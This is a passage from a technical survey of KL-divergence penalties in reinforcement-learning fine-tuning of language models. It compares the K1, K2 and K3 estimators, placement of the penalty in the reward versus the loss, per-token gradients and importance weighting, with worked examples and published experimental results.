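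A reward model that scores all the likely responses alike causes the same problem, so the lower bound on training time that Razin and colleagues proved grows as the variance of the scores falls. A small gradient at the start isn't enough to prove the bound, because the gradient could grow quickly. They ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small when the variance is low.

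Their main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and used a strong reward model as the gold reward. They compared five learned proxies with an artificial scorer, which they made by shrinking the differences between gold scores without changing their order. They scaled all the scorers to the same range, then measured the variance of each scorer's scores on the initial policy's responses. The artificial scorer ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of 0.11. The proxies ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses correctly, but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63.

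The perfectly accurate scorer raised the gold reward much more slowly than the proxies whose scores varied more. Across the five proxies and the artificial scorer, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is weak evidence against accuracy, because it comes from only six scorers, one of them built to be accurate and give nearly constant scores. More accurate scorers typically left the policy closer to π0 at the same gold reward, so slower training in these runs did not mean that the policy drifted further for the same gain.

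A developer can partly correct for compressed scores by raising the learning rate or by dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, but this also amplifies noise. Neither correction helps if every sampled response earns exactly the same reward.

### What the constructions imply for real models

Theorem 2.1 relies on a suboptimal response whose reward is close to the best. With a single prompt and rewards of 0 or 1, the average reward is the probability of an optimal response, so one cannot fall while the other rises. The construction is therefore more relevant to the graded scores of a reward model than to a pass-or-fail check.

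Across several prompts, coverage can worsen as average reward rises, even with 0/1 rewards. Suppose the success rate rises from 50% to 100% on one prompt but falls from 10% to one in a million on another. Average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but C rises from 6 to about 500,000. Theorem 2.1 does not cover this case because its policies share no parameters. The paper conjectures that collapse persists with noisy gradients and more complex networks, but does not prove it.

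Experiments on real models estimate coverage with Pass@N, the share of problems solved within N attempts. Cheng and colleagues found that RL most often raised Pass@1 and lowered Pass@1024 relative to the base model, especially in mathematics. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B could solve 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Its RL-trained version could solve 19, all of them among the 23. On a set of coding problems, the RL-trained model failed on a few that its starting model could solve and solved only one that the starting model could not.

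Lucky guesses may exaggerate these losses. The examination's answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that Pass@N at large N partly measures such guessing. It proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen fraction of the model's responses are correct, which changes the ranking of popular RL algorithms.

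RL can also improve coverage. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a puzzle task on which the base model rarely succeeded. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. The training data contained no BoxNet puzzles, so the gain must have come from other prompts. In their account, RL shifts the model's preferences among reasoning strategies, and a strategy that is rare on a hard problem may be common and well rewarded on easier ones. If so, the one-in-a-million calculation is too pessimistic for prompts that share a useful strategy with others. But the same shift can suppress strategies that a different task needs.

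They also found that 12.7% of the RL-trained model's responses used a strategy absent from 16 base-model responses to the same question. This is weak evidence of new abilities, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses.

Sampling more responses per prompt can help too. In a small comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, going from 8 to 32 responses raised Pass@128, even though the run stopped before its Pass@1 had converged. None of these experiments tracked the probability of the best responses step by step, so they can't show whether the losses come from the mechanism in Theorem 2.1, from sampling noise or from interference between prompts.

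## KL estimators and the gradients they produce

The gradient calculations in the last two sections used the exact KL penalty. A training program cannot compute KL(π‖π0) exactly, because it is an average over every response the model could write. The program instead estimates it from sampled responses, usually with one of three formulas, K1, K2 and K3. Some uses of these formulas produce the wrong gradient, which moves the run's endpoint away from π*. This section treats a whole response as a single draw from π. Real programs usually apply the formulas to each token, and the next section covers the complications this adds.

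### K1, K2 and K3 as estimates of the KL

For a response y drawn from π, with π and π0 standing for the two probabilities of y, the formulas are

- K1 = log(π/π0),
- K2 = ½ · (log(π/π0))²,
- K3 = π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π).

The names and the standard comparison come from Schulman's (2020) blog post *Approximating KL Divergence*. The KL is the expected value of K1, so K1 is an unbiased estimator. It is noisy, though, and when π and π0 are close, it is negative for about half the samples. K2 is never negative, and its average is close to the KL when the two policies are close.

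K3 adds π0/π − 1 to K1. The average of π0/π under π is Σ π · π0/π = Σ π0 = 1, so the added term averages to zero and K3 is unbiased. The added term tends to be high when K1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. K3 is never negative because log x is never more than x − 1.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single estimate was 20 times the KL for K1 and 1.42 times for K2 and K3, and K2's bias was 0.2% of the KL. With a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations for K1, K2 and K3 were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the KL, and K2's bias was 25%. Schulman concluded that K3 appeared to be "a strictly better estimator" than K2.

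At the running example's posterior for β = 0.5, the formulas give these values:

| Estimator | Value for W | Value for A or B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −1.27 | 0.73 | 0.394 | 0.75 |
| K2 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.358 | 0.20 |
| K3 | 1.29 | 0.21 | 0.394 | 0.40 |

K3 loses its advantage when the policy almost never produces a response that π0 often produces. Suppose training has cut the probability of W to one in a million and kept A and B at 3:1. The KL is 0.916, and K1 gives 0.916 for every correct response. K3 gives 0.316 for every correct response and about 600,000 for W. K3 has the right average, but a batch of a few thousand responses will almost never contain W, so the estimate will usually be about a third of the true KL. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that K3 is biased if π0 can produce responses that π cannot,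 and that its variance can be infinite.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a wrong gradient

The two-part split of the gradient from the first section applies to any estimate K. Applying the product rule to Σ π · K, and using ∇π = π · ∇log π, gives

∇E_π[K] = E_π[K · ∇log π] + E_π[∇K].

The K · ∇log π term comes from the change in sampling, and the ∇K term comes from the change in the formula's value. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) calls this result the Generalized Policy Gradient Theorem.

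When the KL is in the reward, the program subtracts β·K from each response's reward as a fixed number. The policy gradient multiplies that number by ∇log π, which gives only the sampling term. When the KL is in the loss, the program adds β·K to the loss and differentiates it. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so it gives only the ∇K term. Each placement therefore omits one of the two terms, and it is correct only if the omitted term averages to zero or the remaining term happens to match the correct gradient anyway.

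All three formulas depend on the weights only through log(π/π0), whose gradient is ∇log π. Whether K is in the reward or the loss, it therefore contributes ∇log π times a multiplier. The multiplier is the value of K in the reward, and the derivative of K with respect to the log ratio in the loss. The true gradient of KL(π‖π0) has the multiplier log(π/π0). Adding a constant to a multiplier doesn't change the expected gradient, because E_π[∇log π] = Σ ∇π = 0.

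The table applies this to all six combinations. Its last column gives the penalty's average push on W's score when the policy is π* from the running example, which has one adjustable score per response. The reward pushes that score by −0.140, so a correct penalty must push it by +0.140 to hold the policy at π*.

| Estimator | Placement | Multiplier on ∇log π | Quantity the penalty really penalizes | Push on W's score at π* |
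|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | log(π/π0) | KL(π‖π0) | +0.140 |
| K1 | Loss | 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| K2 | Reward | ½ · (log(π/π0))² | E_π[K2] − KL(π‖π0) | −0.038 |
| K2 | Loss | log(π/π0) | KL(π‖π0) | +0.140 |
| K3 | Reward | π0/π − 1 + log(π/π0) | KL(π‖π0) − KL(π0‖π) | −0.075 |
| K3 | Loss | 1 − π0/π | KL(π0‖π) | +0.216 |

### The two correct combinations

Early RLHF methods, including InstructGPT, put k1 in the reward. This gives the correct gradient in expectation because the omitted term, ∇log π, averages to zero over samples from π.

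K2 in the loss also gives an unbiased gradient, although its estimate of the KL value is biased. Differentiating ½ · (log(π/π0))² gives log(π/π0) · ∇log π, so ∇log π has the same multiplier as when K1 is in the reward. Tang and Munos derived this gradient in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (June 2025). Liu and colleagues later stated as a theorem that K2 in the loss and K1 in the reward have the same expected gradient when the samples come from the current policy.

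Putting K1 in the reward and putting K2 in the loss are equivalent on average, but they can behave differently in a real run. RL algorithms subtract a baseline, such as the average reward of the other samples, from each reward. With K1 in the reward, this baseline includes the penalty. At π* in the running example, r − 0.5 · K1 equals 0.634 for W, A and B alike, so subtracting the baseline leaves zero and no sampled response causes an update. With K2 in the loss, the baseline normally covers only the reward. Every sampled response at π* then causes an update with coefficient −0.197. These updates average out over many samples but add noise to each step.

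GRPO's normalization also affects K1 in the reward and K2 in the loss differently. If the program subtracts β·K1 from the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation s, the division rescales reward and penalty together, so β still sets their relative weight. A K2 term in the loss is not divided by s, so its effective coefficient is β·s, as described earlier.

### K1 in the loss, and K2 or K3 in the reward

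K1 in the loss has a multiplier of 1 for every response, so the reference policy drops out of the gradient, and the gradient averages to zero. This in effect sets β to zero and adds noise. In the running example, every policy that avoids W is again optimal. Tang and Munos tried to shrink the KL between two policies by descending this gradient alone, but the KL grew over time, which they attribute to random drift.

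The average of ∇log π is zero only while the samples come from the current policy π. PPO and GRPO often take several gradient steps on one batch, so later steps use samples from an older policy π_k. The average of ∇log π under π_k is −∇KL(π_k‖π), so from the second step on, reducing the K1 term in the loss increases KL(π_k‖π). This pushes the policy away from the one that generated the samples, whereas a stabilizing penalty should keep the two close.

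Using K3 in the reward is worse. At π*, K3 is 1.29 for W and 0.21 for a correct response, so the program deducts more from W, although W has already lost most of its reference probability and a penalty on drift should favour it. K1 does favour W, because it is −1.27 for W and subtracting it raises W's reward. K3 is never negative, so subtracting it never raises a reward, and the largest deductions fall on responses that have become much rarer than under π0.

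Shah and colleagues derived the bias exactly. In the single-draw case, K3 in the reward gives the gradient of KL(π‖π0) minus the gradient of KL(π0‖π). The run therefore maximizes

E_π[r] − β · KL(π‖π0) + β · KL(π0‖π).

KL(π0‖π) grows without limit as π's probability for any response π0 can produce approaches zero, so this objective has no maximum. In the running example at β = 0.5, W's probability falls toward zero, and the penalty speeds the fall. This fits the collapses that Shah and colleagues saw in language models with K3 in the reward.

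K2 in the reward has a milder form of the same flaw, since it also deducts more from a response the further its probability moves from π0 in either direction. Its objective does have a maximum, but at β = 0.5 in the running example that maximum is the "correct only, 3:1" policy, which gives W zero probability despite the penalty.

### Where K3 in the loss ends up

K3 in the loss matters most in practice because GRPO made it popular. *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, used it as the penalty. The gradient of K3 has two parts. The part from log(π/π0) averages to zero, as K1's does. The part from π0/π gives

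E_π[ −(π0/π) · ∇log π ] = −Σ π0 · ∇log π = ∇KL(π0‖π).

So the run follows the forward KL, KL(π0 ‖ π), which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL.

They also showed that the penalty's whole effect comes from the term π0/π − 1, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any number λ leaves the estimate unbiased but changes the gradient to λ · ∇KL(π0‖π), so the penalty disappears at λ = 0 and doubles at λ = 2. λ should affect only the noise, but it also sets the strength of the penalty, and they call the regularization "completely incidental".

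The run has a well-defined optimum, which maximizes E_π[r] − β · KL(π0‖π). The derivative of this objective with respect to the probability of a response is r + β·π0/π. At the optimum this must equal the same constant c for all responses, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would raise the objective. Solving for π gives

π(y) = β · π0(y) / (c − r(y)),

where c is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one.

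In the running example at β = 0.5, W gets probability 0.3/c, and A and B together get 0.2/(c − 1). These sum to one when c ≈ 1.262, which gives W 0.238, A 0.572 and B 0.191, whereas the posterior gives W 0.169. A and B keep their 3:1 ratio because they earn equal rewards. As with best-of-N, the policy is therefore still a tilted posterior, with β ≈ 0.64 instead of 0.5. It is on the reward–KL frontier, but at a different point from the one the developer chose.

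The gap widens as β falls:

| β | W under the posterior | W with K3 in the loss | β of the matching posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.476 | 0.475 | 1.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.169 | 0.238 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.00007 | 0.058 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.000000003 | 0.029 | 0.26 |

At weak tilts the two targets nearly agree, because all reasonable divergences are nearly the same when π is close to π0. At strong tilts the probability of wrong answers falls exponentially in 1/β under the posterior, but only in proportion to β under the forward KL. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves the related bound that the total probability outside the best option is at most β · (1 − π0(best)) / Δ, where Δ is the reward gap between the best option and the next. In the running example the bound is 0.6β, which gives 0.03 at β = 0.05, where the exact value is 0.029.

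The same bound holds however rare the best response is under π0, but when that response is very rare, the forward KL restrains the policy much less than the reverse KL does. In the earlier prompt, π0 writes the single good response once in a million attempts. At β = 0.1 the posterior gives that response about 2%, while the optimum for K3 in the loss gives it 90%. Raising it from one in a million to 90% adds about 12 nats to KL(π‖π0) but only 2.3 nats to KL(π0‖π), because the forward KL averages over what π0 writes and so gives almost no weight to a response π0 rarely produces. Compared with the posterior, K3 in the loss keeps more probability on common wrong answers when correct ones are also common, and it allows larger gains for rare correct answers if training can find them.

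### Three levels of reward

Two reward levels hide a further difference. Suppose A is only partly right and earns 0.5, while W still earns 0 and B earns 1. The reference policy and β = 0.5 stay the same. Solving for c gives about 1.104, and the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | W | A | B | Expected reward | KL(π‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference π0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0 |
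| Posterior, β = 0.5 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.532 | 0.297 |
| K3 in the loss, β = 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.480 | 0.604 | 0.491 |
| Posterior, β ≈ 0.404 | 0.213 | 0.366 | 0.421 | 0.604 | 0.458 |

A tilted posterior multiplies the reference odds by the same factor for each equal step in reward. At β = 0.5 and a step of 0.5, that factor is e, about 2.72, both from W to A and from A to B. With K3 in the loss, the factor is (c − 0)/(c − 0.5) ≈ 1.83 from W to A and (c − 0.5)/(c − 1) ≈ 5.80 from A to B. These factors would imply β ≈ 0.83 and β ≈ 0.28 respectively, so the policy is not a tilted posterior for any β.

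The forward KL target lies below the frontier because the posterior for β ≈ 0.404 earns the same reward with 0.033 nats less drift. The excess is modest here, about 7% of the KL, but adjusting β cannot remove it. The forward KL target strongly favours the best response over the second best but hardly distinguishes the second best from the worst. Reward models give every response a different score, so this distortion matters more for RLHF than for reasoning RL with rewards of 0 or 1.

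### Tang and Munos's tabular experiments

Tang and Munos tested these predictions in a setting small enough to compute π* exactly. The policy chose among 100 options and had one adjustable score for each. They drew the reference policy's scores and the rewards from normal distributions, started the policy at π0, and repeated each experiment 100 times. Each update used a learning rate of 1 and, by default, four sampled options. The baseline for each sample was the average reward of the other samples. The reward part of the gradient was identical across methods, so any difference came from the penalty.

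With the correct gradient, log(π/π0) · ∇log π, KL(π‖π*) fell during training and levelled off above zero. It levelled off lower with 16 samples per update, and lower still with 64. With K1 or K3 in the loss, the policy ended no closer to π* than it started. This is surprising for K3, whose optimum in the running example is only 0.015 nats from the posterior, but the two can be much further apart with 100 options and widely spread rewards.

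As the number of samples increased, the distance between the policy trained with K3 in the loss and the posterior π* stopped falling, while its distance from βπ0/(c − r) kept falling. This is the best evidence that K3 in the loss has its own target, because if noise were the only cause, both distances would have kept falling. The experiment cannot show how much the difference matters for language models, where runs often stay close to π0. In the same paper's test with an 8-billion-parameter model and little drift, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient produced similar reward–KL curves.

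### Rare samples and large pushes

The multipliers also differ on individual samples. If a response has become 1,000 times more likely than under π0, the correct multiplier is 6.9, but using K3 in the loss gives 0.999 and can never give more than 1. If the response has become 1,000 times less likely, the correct multiplier is −6.9 and K3's is −999. Liu and colleagues proved that the variance of K3's multiplier is the chi-squared divergence between π0 and π, which becomes very large when π gives little probability to a response that is common under π0.

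The resulting average push is moderate. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) gives both gradients for a policy with one score per response. The forward KL pulls each score by π0 − π. The reverse KL pulls it by π · (KL(π‖π0) − log(π/π0)), which goes to zero as π does. In the earlier example where a near miss crowds out the best response, the reverse KL is too weak to bring the best response back once it is rare. The forward KL would keep pulling its score up by about β·π0 at every step, however rare it became.

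Training from samples mostly loses this benefit. If the best response's probability has fallen to one in a million, K3 in the loss supplies the pull only when that response is sampled, as one enormous gradient about once per million samples. A run that never samples the response never gets the pull. Large batches or an exact sum over options would capture it, but an exact sum over whole responses is impossible.

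### Ways to restore the intended gradient

Adding the same estimate to both the reward and the loss gives both halves of the gradient. For K3, the multipliers add up to (π0/π − 1 + log(π/π0)) + (1 − π0/π) = log(π/π0), which is correct. For K1, they add up to log(π/π0) + 1, which is correct on average. Shah and colleagues tested this double placement with both estimators, but the settings they recommend for common training libraries put K1 only in the reward. Double placement does not work for K2, because the two halves give the gradient of K2's average, which differs from the KL.

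*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) introduces two estimators, K3++ and K4, that give both an unbiased value and an unbiased gradient when placed in the loss. None of K1, K2 and K3 does both. K3++ multiplies K3 by π divided by a frozen copy of π. This ratio equals 1, so it leaves the value unchanged, but differentiating it supplies the sampling term missing from K3's gradient. K4 is simpler and multiplies the same ratio by a frozen log(π/π0).

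All these corrections assume samples from the current policy. With samples from an older policy π_k, each term must also be weighted by π/π_k. PPO's update already contains this ratio, so K1 in the reward usually receives the weight, but penalties in the loss usually don't. Zhang and colleagues point out that GRPO omits it, so after the first step on a batch, GRPO's penalty is no longer exactly the forward KL either.

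Rounding can also erase the penalty when π is very close to π0, as at the start of a run. In an example from Amos, the log ratio is 10^-8, and calculating K3 directly in 32-bit arithmetic returns zero for both the value and the gradient. The true penalty is tiny there, so the effect on training may be small, but Amos did not measure it.

Researchers disagree about whether using K3 in the loss is a mistake. Tang and Munos call it a bug, while Zhang and colleagues treat the choice between forward and reverse KL as a design decision and derive a correct loss for each. A developer who wants the forward KL can reasonably use K3 in the loss, but β then loses its usual meaning, and the trained policy is not the Bayesian posterior, π0 reweighted by exp(r/β), even if the run converges perfectly.

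## Penalty placement over a sequence of tokens

The previous section treated a whole response as a single draw, but training programs usually apply K1, K2 and K3 to each token and add up the results. K1 in the reward still gives the correct gradient, but K2 in the loss does not, because differentiating the penalty one token at a time leaves out how early tokens affect later ones.

### How an early token changes later penalties

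The log ratio of a response is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, so the KL of whole responses is an expected sum of token KLs:

KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ KL_1 + KL_2 + … + KL_T ].

KL_t is the divergence between the two policies' distributions for token t, given the tokens already written (the prefix). The policy being trained affects both the size of each KL_t and which prefixes occur, so making an early token more likely changes the penalties on later tokens.

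In the three-level version of the running example, W earns 0, A earns 0.5 and B earns 1. Here each response is two tokens long. The first token is either w, which leads to W, or c, which leads to A or B. Under π0, c has probability 0.4, and after c the second token gives A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25. Under the posterior for β = 0.5, c has probability 0.721, and A and B follow it with probabilities 0.525 and 0.475. The first token's KL is 0.212 nats. The second token's KL is 0.118 nats after c and zero after w, which always leads to W. The total is 0.212 + 0.721 × 0.118 ≈ 0.297 nats, as in the earlier table.

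Writing c therefore adds a penalty of 0.118 nats at the next token, or 0.059 units of reward. A correct penalty has to count this against the first token.

### What a token-level loss leaves out

GRPO adds a KL estimate to the loss at each token and differentiates it. Tang and Munos found the same design in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled prefix as fixed, so the penalty at the second token changes only that token's probabilities. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient.

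At the posterior in the two-token example, the reward pushes the score of c up by 0.148, and a correct penalty pushes it down by the same amount. A token-level loss pushes it down by only 0.136, even if it uses the exact KL gradient at each token, so the probability of c keeps rising until it reaches 0.745.

K1 in the reward avoids this error. The program subtracts β times the summed log ratio from the reward, then multiplies the result by the gradient of every token's log-probability. The second token's penalty therefore reaches the first token through the return, which is the total reward after a token. At the posterior, the penalized return is 0.384 for W, A and B, so the expected gradient is zero. In PPO, the value model has to carry part of this signal back, with the errors described earlier.

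The table shows where each version settles when every token has its own adjustable scores.

| Penalty | W | A | B | Expected reward | KL(π‖π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (the posterior) | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.532 | 0.297 |
| Exact KL gradient at each token only | 0.255 | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.549 | 0.332 |
| K3 in the loss, per token | 0.291 | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.532 | 0.298 |
| K3 in the loss, whole response | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.480 | 0.604 | 0.491 |

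Both token-level versions have small errors here. Per-token K3 ends up almost at the posterior because, with these numbers, its two errors happen to nearly cancel. The forward KL at the first token pushes c down, and the missing penalty for the second token pushes it up.

The error can be larger in longer responses. If later behaviour stays fixed, a token-level loss inflates the odds of one next token over another by the exponential of how much more later KL the first token leads to. In the example, the factor is exp(0.118) ≈ 1.13. If one line of reasoning adds 5 nats more KL than another over the next few hundred tokens, the factor is about 150. The loss therefore penalizes openings that lead to high later KL too weakly.

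### Why per-token K3 matches no sequence divergence

When K3 is added to the loss at each token, its expected gradient is the gradient of the next-token KL(π0‖π), averaged over prefixes written by π. The forward KL of whole responses has a similar gradient, but averaged over prefixes from π0. The reverse KL of whole responses uses prefixes from π, but its next-token divergence is KL(π‖π0). Per-token K3 therefore matches neither, and Tang and Munos conclude that its gradient is not even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence.

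The loss omits part of the gradient of the expected sum of these forward token KLs under π. The omitted part comes from the change in which prefixes occur as π changes, so defining that sum as a new divergence would not give the loss's gradient.

The update is not the gradient of any function. If it were, the second token's score would affect the first token's push exactly as much as the first token's score affects the second token's push. In the two-token example, the first token's penalty does not depend on the second token's probabilities, but the second token's penalty grows with the probability of c, which the first token's score controls. The exact KL gradient at each token fails the same test. Shah and colleagues warn that updates of this kind need not be stable near an optimum. The two-token example does settle, because the second token's probabilities settle regardless of the first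 token's.

### The full gradient and its noise

Tang and Munos give two correct estimators for a sampled response. The simpler one multiplies the total log ratio by the gradient of the response's log-probability. The other, which they call the cumulative estimator, drops the terms that average to zero:

Σ_t ( log ratio of token t + log ratios of all later tokens ) · ∇log π(token t).

A token cannot affect the log ratios of the tokens before it, so dropping those log ratios removes almost half of the terms in the sum without changing the sum's average.

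Including the later tokens makes the estimate noisier. Suppose the KL is 0.02 nats per token over 400 tokens. Each token's log ratio then has a standard deviation of about 0.2, and their sum has a standard deviation of about 4 if the tokens vary independently, so the multiplier on the first token is about 20 times noisier than in a token-level loss. At β = 0.05 this adds noise of about 0.2 to the return, which is tolerable next to a 0/1 reward whose standard deviation can reach 0.5. The noise is a much bigger problem when the KL is the whole objective. Tang and Munos also reduce the noise of the simpler estimator by subtracting the average total log ratio of the other responses, but they note that a useful baseline for each token is hard to compute.

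Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical method, replaces a random quantity with its exact average wherever that average is available. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) applies it by replacing each sampled log ratio with the exact KL_t for that prefix. A language model already computes a probability for every next token, so this adds little computation. The estimate is unbiased, never negative and no noisier than K1. At the posterior in the two-token example, K1 gives −0.77 for W, 0.23 for A and 1.23 for B, while the Rao–Blackwellized estimate gives 0.212 for W and 0.330 for A and B. The standard deviation falls from 0.79 to 0.05.

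The improvement was smaller in a real model, GPT-2 fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. The KL was 6.76 nats, and the standard deviation of a one-sample estimate, aggregated over prompts, fell from 0.16 to 0.11. K3 was much worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability and the noise to negative reviews that the original model readily writes but the fine-tuned model rarely does.

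They also derive a Rao–Blackwellized estimate of the gradient, which includes the effect of each token on later ones. Putting the exact KL_t in the loss would reduce noise but still give only a partial gradient. They trained 18 models with each gradient estimator, using β between 0.01 and 0.1. The Rao–Blackwellized runs produced 76% of the points on the frontier of best reward–KL trade-offs among all 36 models, and 95% of the frontier points below 5 nats. The frontier only compares the trained models with each other, so it does not show how close any of them came to the best achievable trade-off.

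### Responses from an older policy

Each term needs the importance weight w = π/π_k when the responses come from an older policy π_k, as they do after the first gradient step on a batch and throughout asynchronous training.

Zhang and colleagues worked out the weight for each kind of KL penalty. A reverse KL penalty has the same weight w as the reward, so the multiplier on ∇log π is w · (r − β·log(π/π0)). A forward KL penalty is an average over samples from π0, so its weight is π0/π_k. In their method the reference is π_k, so this weight is 1.

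GRPO omits the weight w from its K3 term, so Zhang and colleagues multiply K3 by w and differentiate the product. The average of w·K3 over samples from π_k is exactly KL(π‖π0), so the penalty becomes the reverse KL again. If the program treats w as a constant when differentiating, the gradient is that of the forward KL instead. Their correction applies to one token at a time, with the prefix still drawn from π_k, so it does not restore the penalty for later tokens.

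The missing weight can matter a lot when samples are old, though real batches are rarely as old as the one in the following example. Suppose the policy in the single-draw running example has reached the posterior for β = 0.5, but the batch still comes from π0 and the program adds an unweighted K2 to the loss. Holding the policy in place requires a push of +0.140 on W's score. The unweighted penalty pushes by +0.341, 2.4 times the required amount, because W makes up 60% of the batch but only 16.9% of the current policy's output.

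Training on samples from older policies does not have to change the optimum. At π*, r − β·log(π/π0) is the same for every response, so subtracting that constant makes every update zero, whatever the weights on the samples. GRPO's optimum shifts because the reward and the penalty get different weights. Tang and Munos make the related point that a squared log ratio over whole responses is the only penalty that preserves the optimum under arbitrary samples.

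Liu and colleagues correct any penalty estimator in the loss by converting it into its equivalent multiplier on ∇log π and recomputing that multiplier with the current policy at every pass over the batch. They then either combine the multiplier with the reward before applying PPO's ratio and clip, or apply a separate ratio and clip to the penalty.

K1 in the reward inherits PPO's ratio automatically, but a gap remains. According to Amini and colleagues, common PPO libraries compute the log ratio with π_k's probabilities, not the current policy's. The exact penalty is

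KL(π‖π0) = E_π[ log(π_k/π0) ] + KL(π‖π_k),

and these programs keep only the first term. The omitted KL(π‖π_k) is zero at the start of each batch and grows as the policy moves, and PPO's clip partly takes its place.

Weighting whole responses correctly requires many samples. If the log weights are roughly normal and the policy has moved 1 nat from π_k, 100 weighted responses give about the same precision as 14 unweighted ones. At 2 nats, they give about the same precision as 2. Shah and colleagues note that practical systems therefore use token-level ratios when the KL is in the reward and omit the ratio when the KL is in the loss, so every common placement is biased for sequence KL on old samples.

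Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Qwen3-4B with about 13,900 mathematics problems. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, final accuracy was 33.5% for GRPO, 44.7% for DAPO, a GRPO variant, and 52.6% for the best of their own versions, which used the reverse KL. But their method also changed the clipping and updated the reference policy during training, so the results do not show that the weights caused the gain. Neither direction of KL was consistently better. With the fully differentiated form of their loss, the forward KL scored higher on the 2024 examination (59.4% to 45.4%), and the reverse KL scored higher on the 2025 examination (52.6% to 47.0%).

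### Language-model experiments with a fresh batch

Three papers compared KL estimators in language models trained on mathematics with samples from the current policy.

| Work | Models | Training data | β | KL placements compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH, 7,500 problems | 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 1 | K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss |
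| Tang and Munos | Llama 3.1 8B | MATH, 7,500 problems | Several, including 0.001 | K1 and K3 in the loss, correct gradient |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B | About 7,300 problems | 0.5 | K1, K2 and K3 in the loss, no penalty |

Shah and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. They used REINFORCE with the other responses to the same prompt as a baseline, and kept the initial model as the reference. They sampled five responses per prompt, each limited to 1,024 tokens. Final scores are accuracies averaged over 32 responses per question and three random seeds. They tested in-domain performance on two sets of mathematics problems and out-of-domain performance on college physics, chemistry and biology questions.

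Before any language model was trained, the gradients were checked on a tiny model of binary sequences with a computable KL. Over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences, the gradients had little bias with K1 in the reward, high bias with K3 in the loss and the highest bias with K3 in the reward.

Putting K1 in the loss failed to restrain the policy in all three papers. Shah and colleagues expected it to behave like training with no penalty. It did in the stable runs, but others became unstable. Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper's text and figure caption disagree about 0.1. Liu and colleagues could barely distinguish it from no penalty on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the 7-billion-parameter model suddenly drifted further from π0 late in training. Tang and Munos found that it gave the least reward for a given KL, whatever the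 β.

K1 in the loss is noisy because it subtracts the constant β from every response's multiplier, which is the same as choosing a bad baseline. With a baseline of 0.5, correct and wrong answers have multipliers of +0.5 and −0.5. At β = 1 these become −0.5 and −1.5, so the update pushes down every sampled response, even a correct one. The average update is unchanged, but it now depends on large pushes cancelling out. This does not explain why Llama was unstable at 0.05 but stable at 0.1, which may be chance.

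With K3 in the reward, Shah and colleagues saw partial or complete collapse in both models at all four values of β, as the single-draw analysis predicts.

**K3 in the loss against a correct gradient.** K3 in the loss and K1 in the reward were both stable in the runs of Shah and colleagues. After 250 steps at β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B did better with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss, with average relative gains of 6.21% in domain and 19.06% out of domain. Llama also did better with K1 in the reward, but its gain was larger in domain (15.94%) than out of domain (3.65%). In a shorter test at β = 0.1, Qwen also did better with K1 or K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient, than with K3 in the loss alone.

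The result is consistent across their tests, but they compare placements at the same β, which can restrain the policy by different amounts depending on the placement. In the single-draw running example, K3 in the loss at β = 0.05 ends at the posterior for β ≈ 0.26. Shah and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as β rose, so part of K1's advantage may come from restraining the policy less. The policies trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to π0 in forward KL and kept more entropy, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it. Shah and colleagues wrote that these observations did not directly explain the difference in performance.

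Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Putting K2 in the loss, which gives the correct gradient for a whole response, kept the policy closer to π0 and gave steadier rewards than putting K3 there. But on mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 29.6 with K2 and 31.4 with K3, compared with 41.4 with no penalty and 19.0 before training. On the smaller model, K2 and K3 were nearly tied, at 24.0 and 24.1. In both papers, the weaker restraint tended to give the higher score. On mathematics with a checkable reward, accuracy at a fixed β is therefore weak evidence of which gradient is better.

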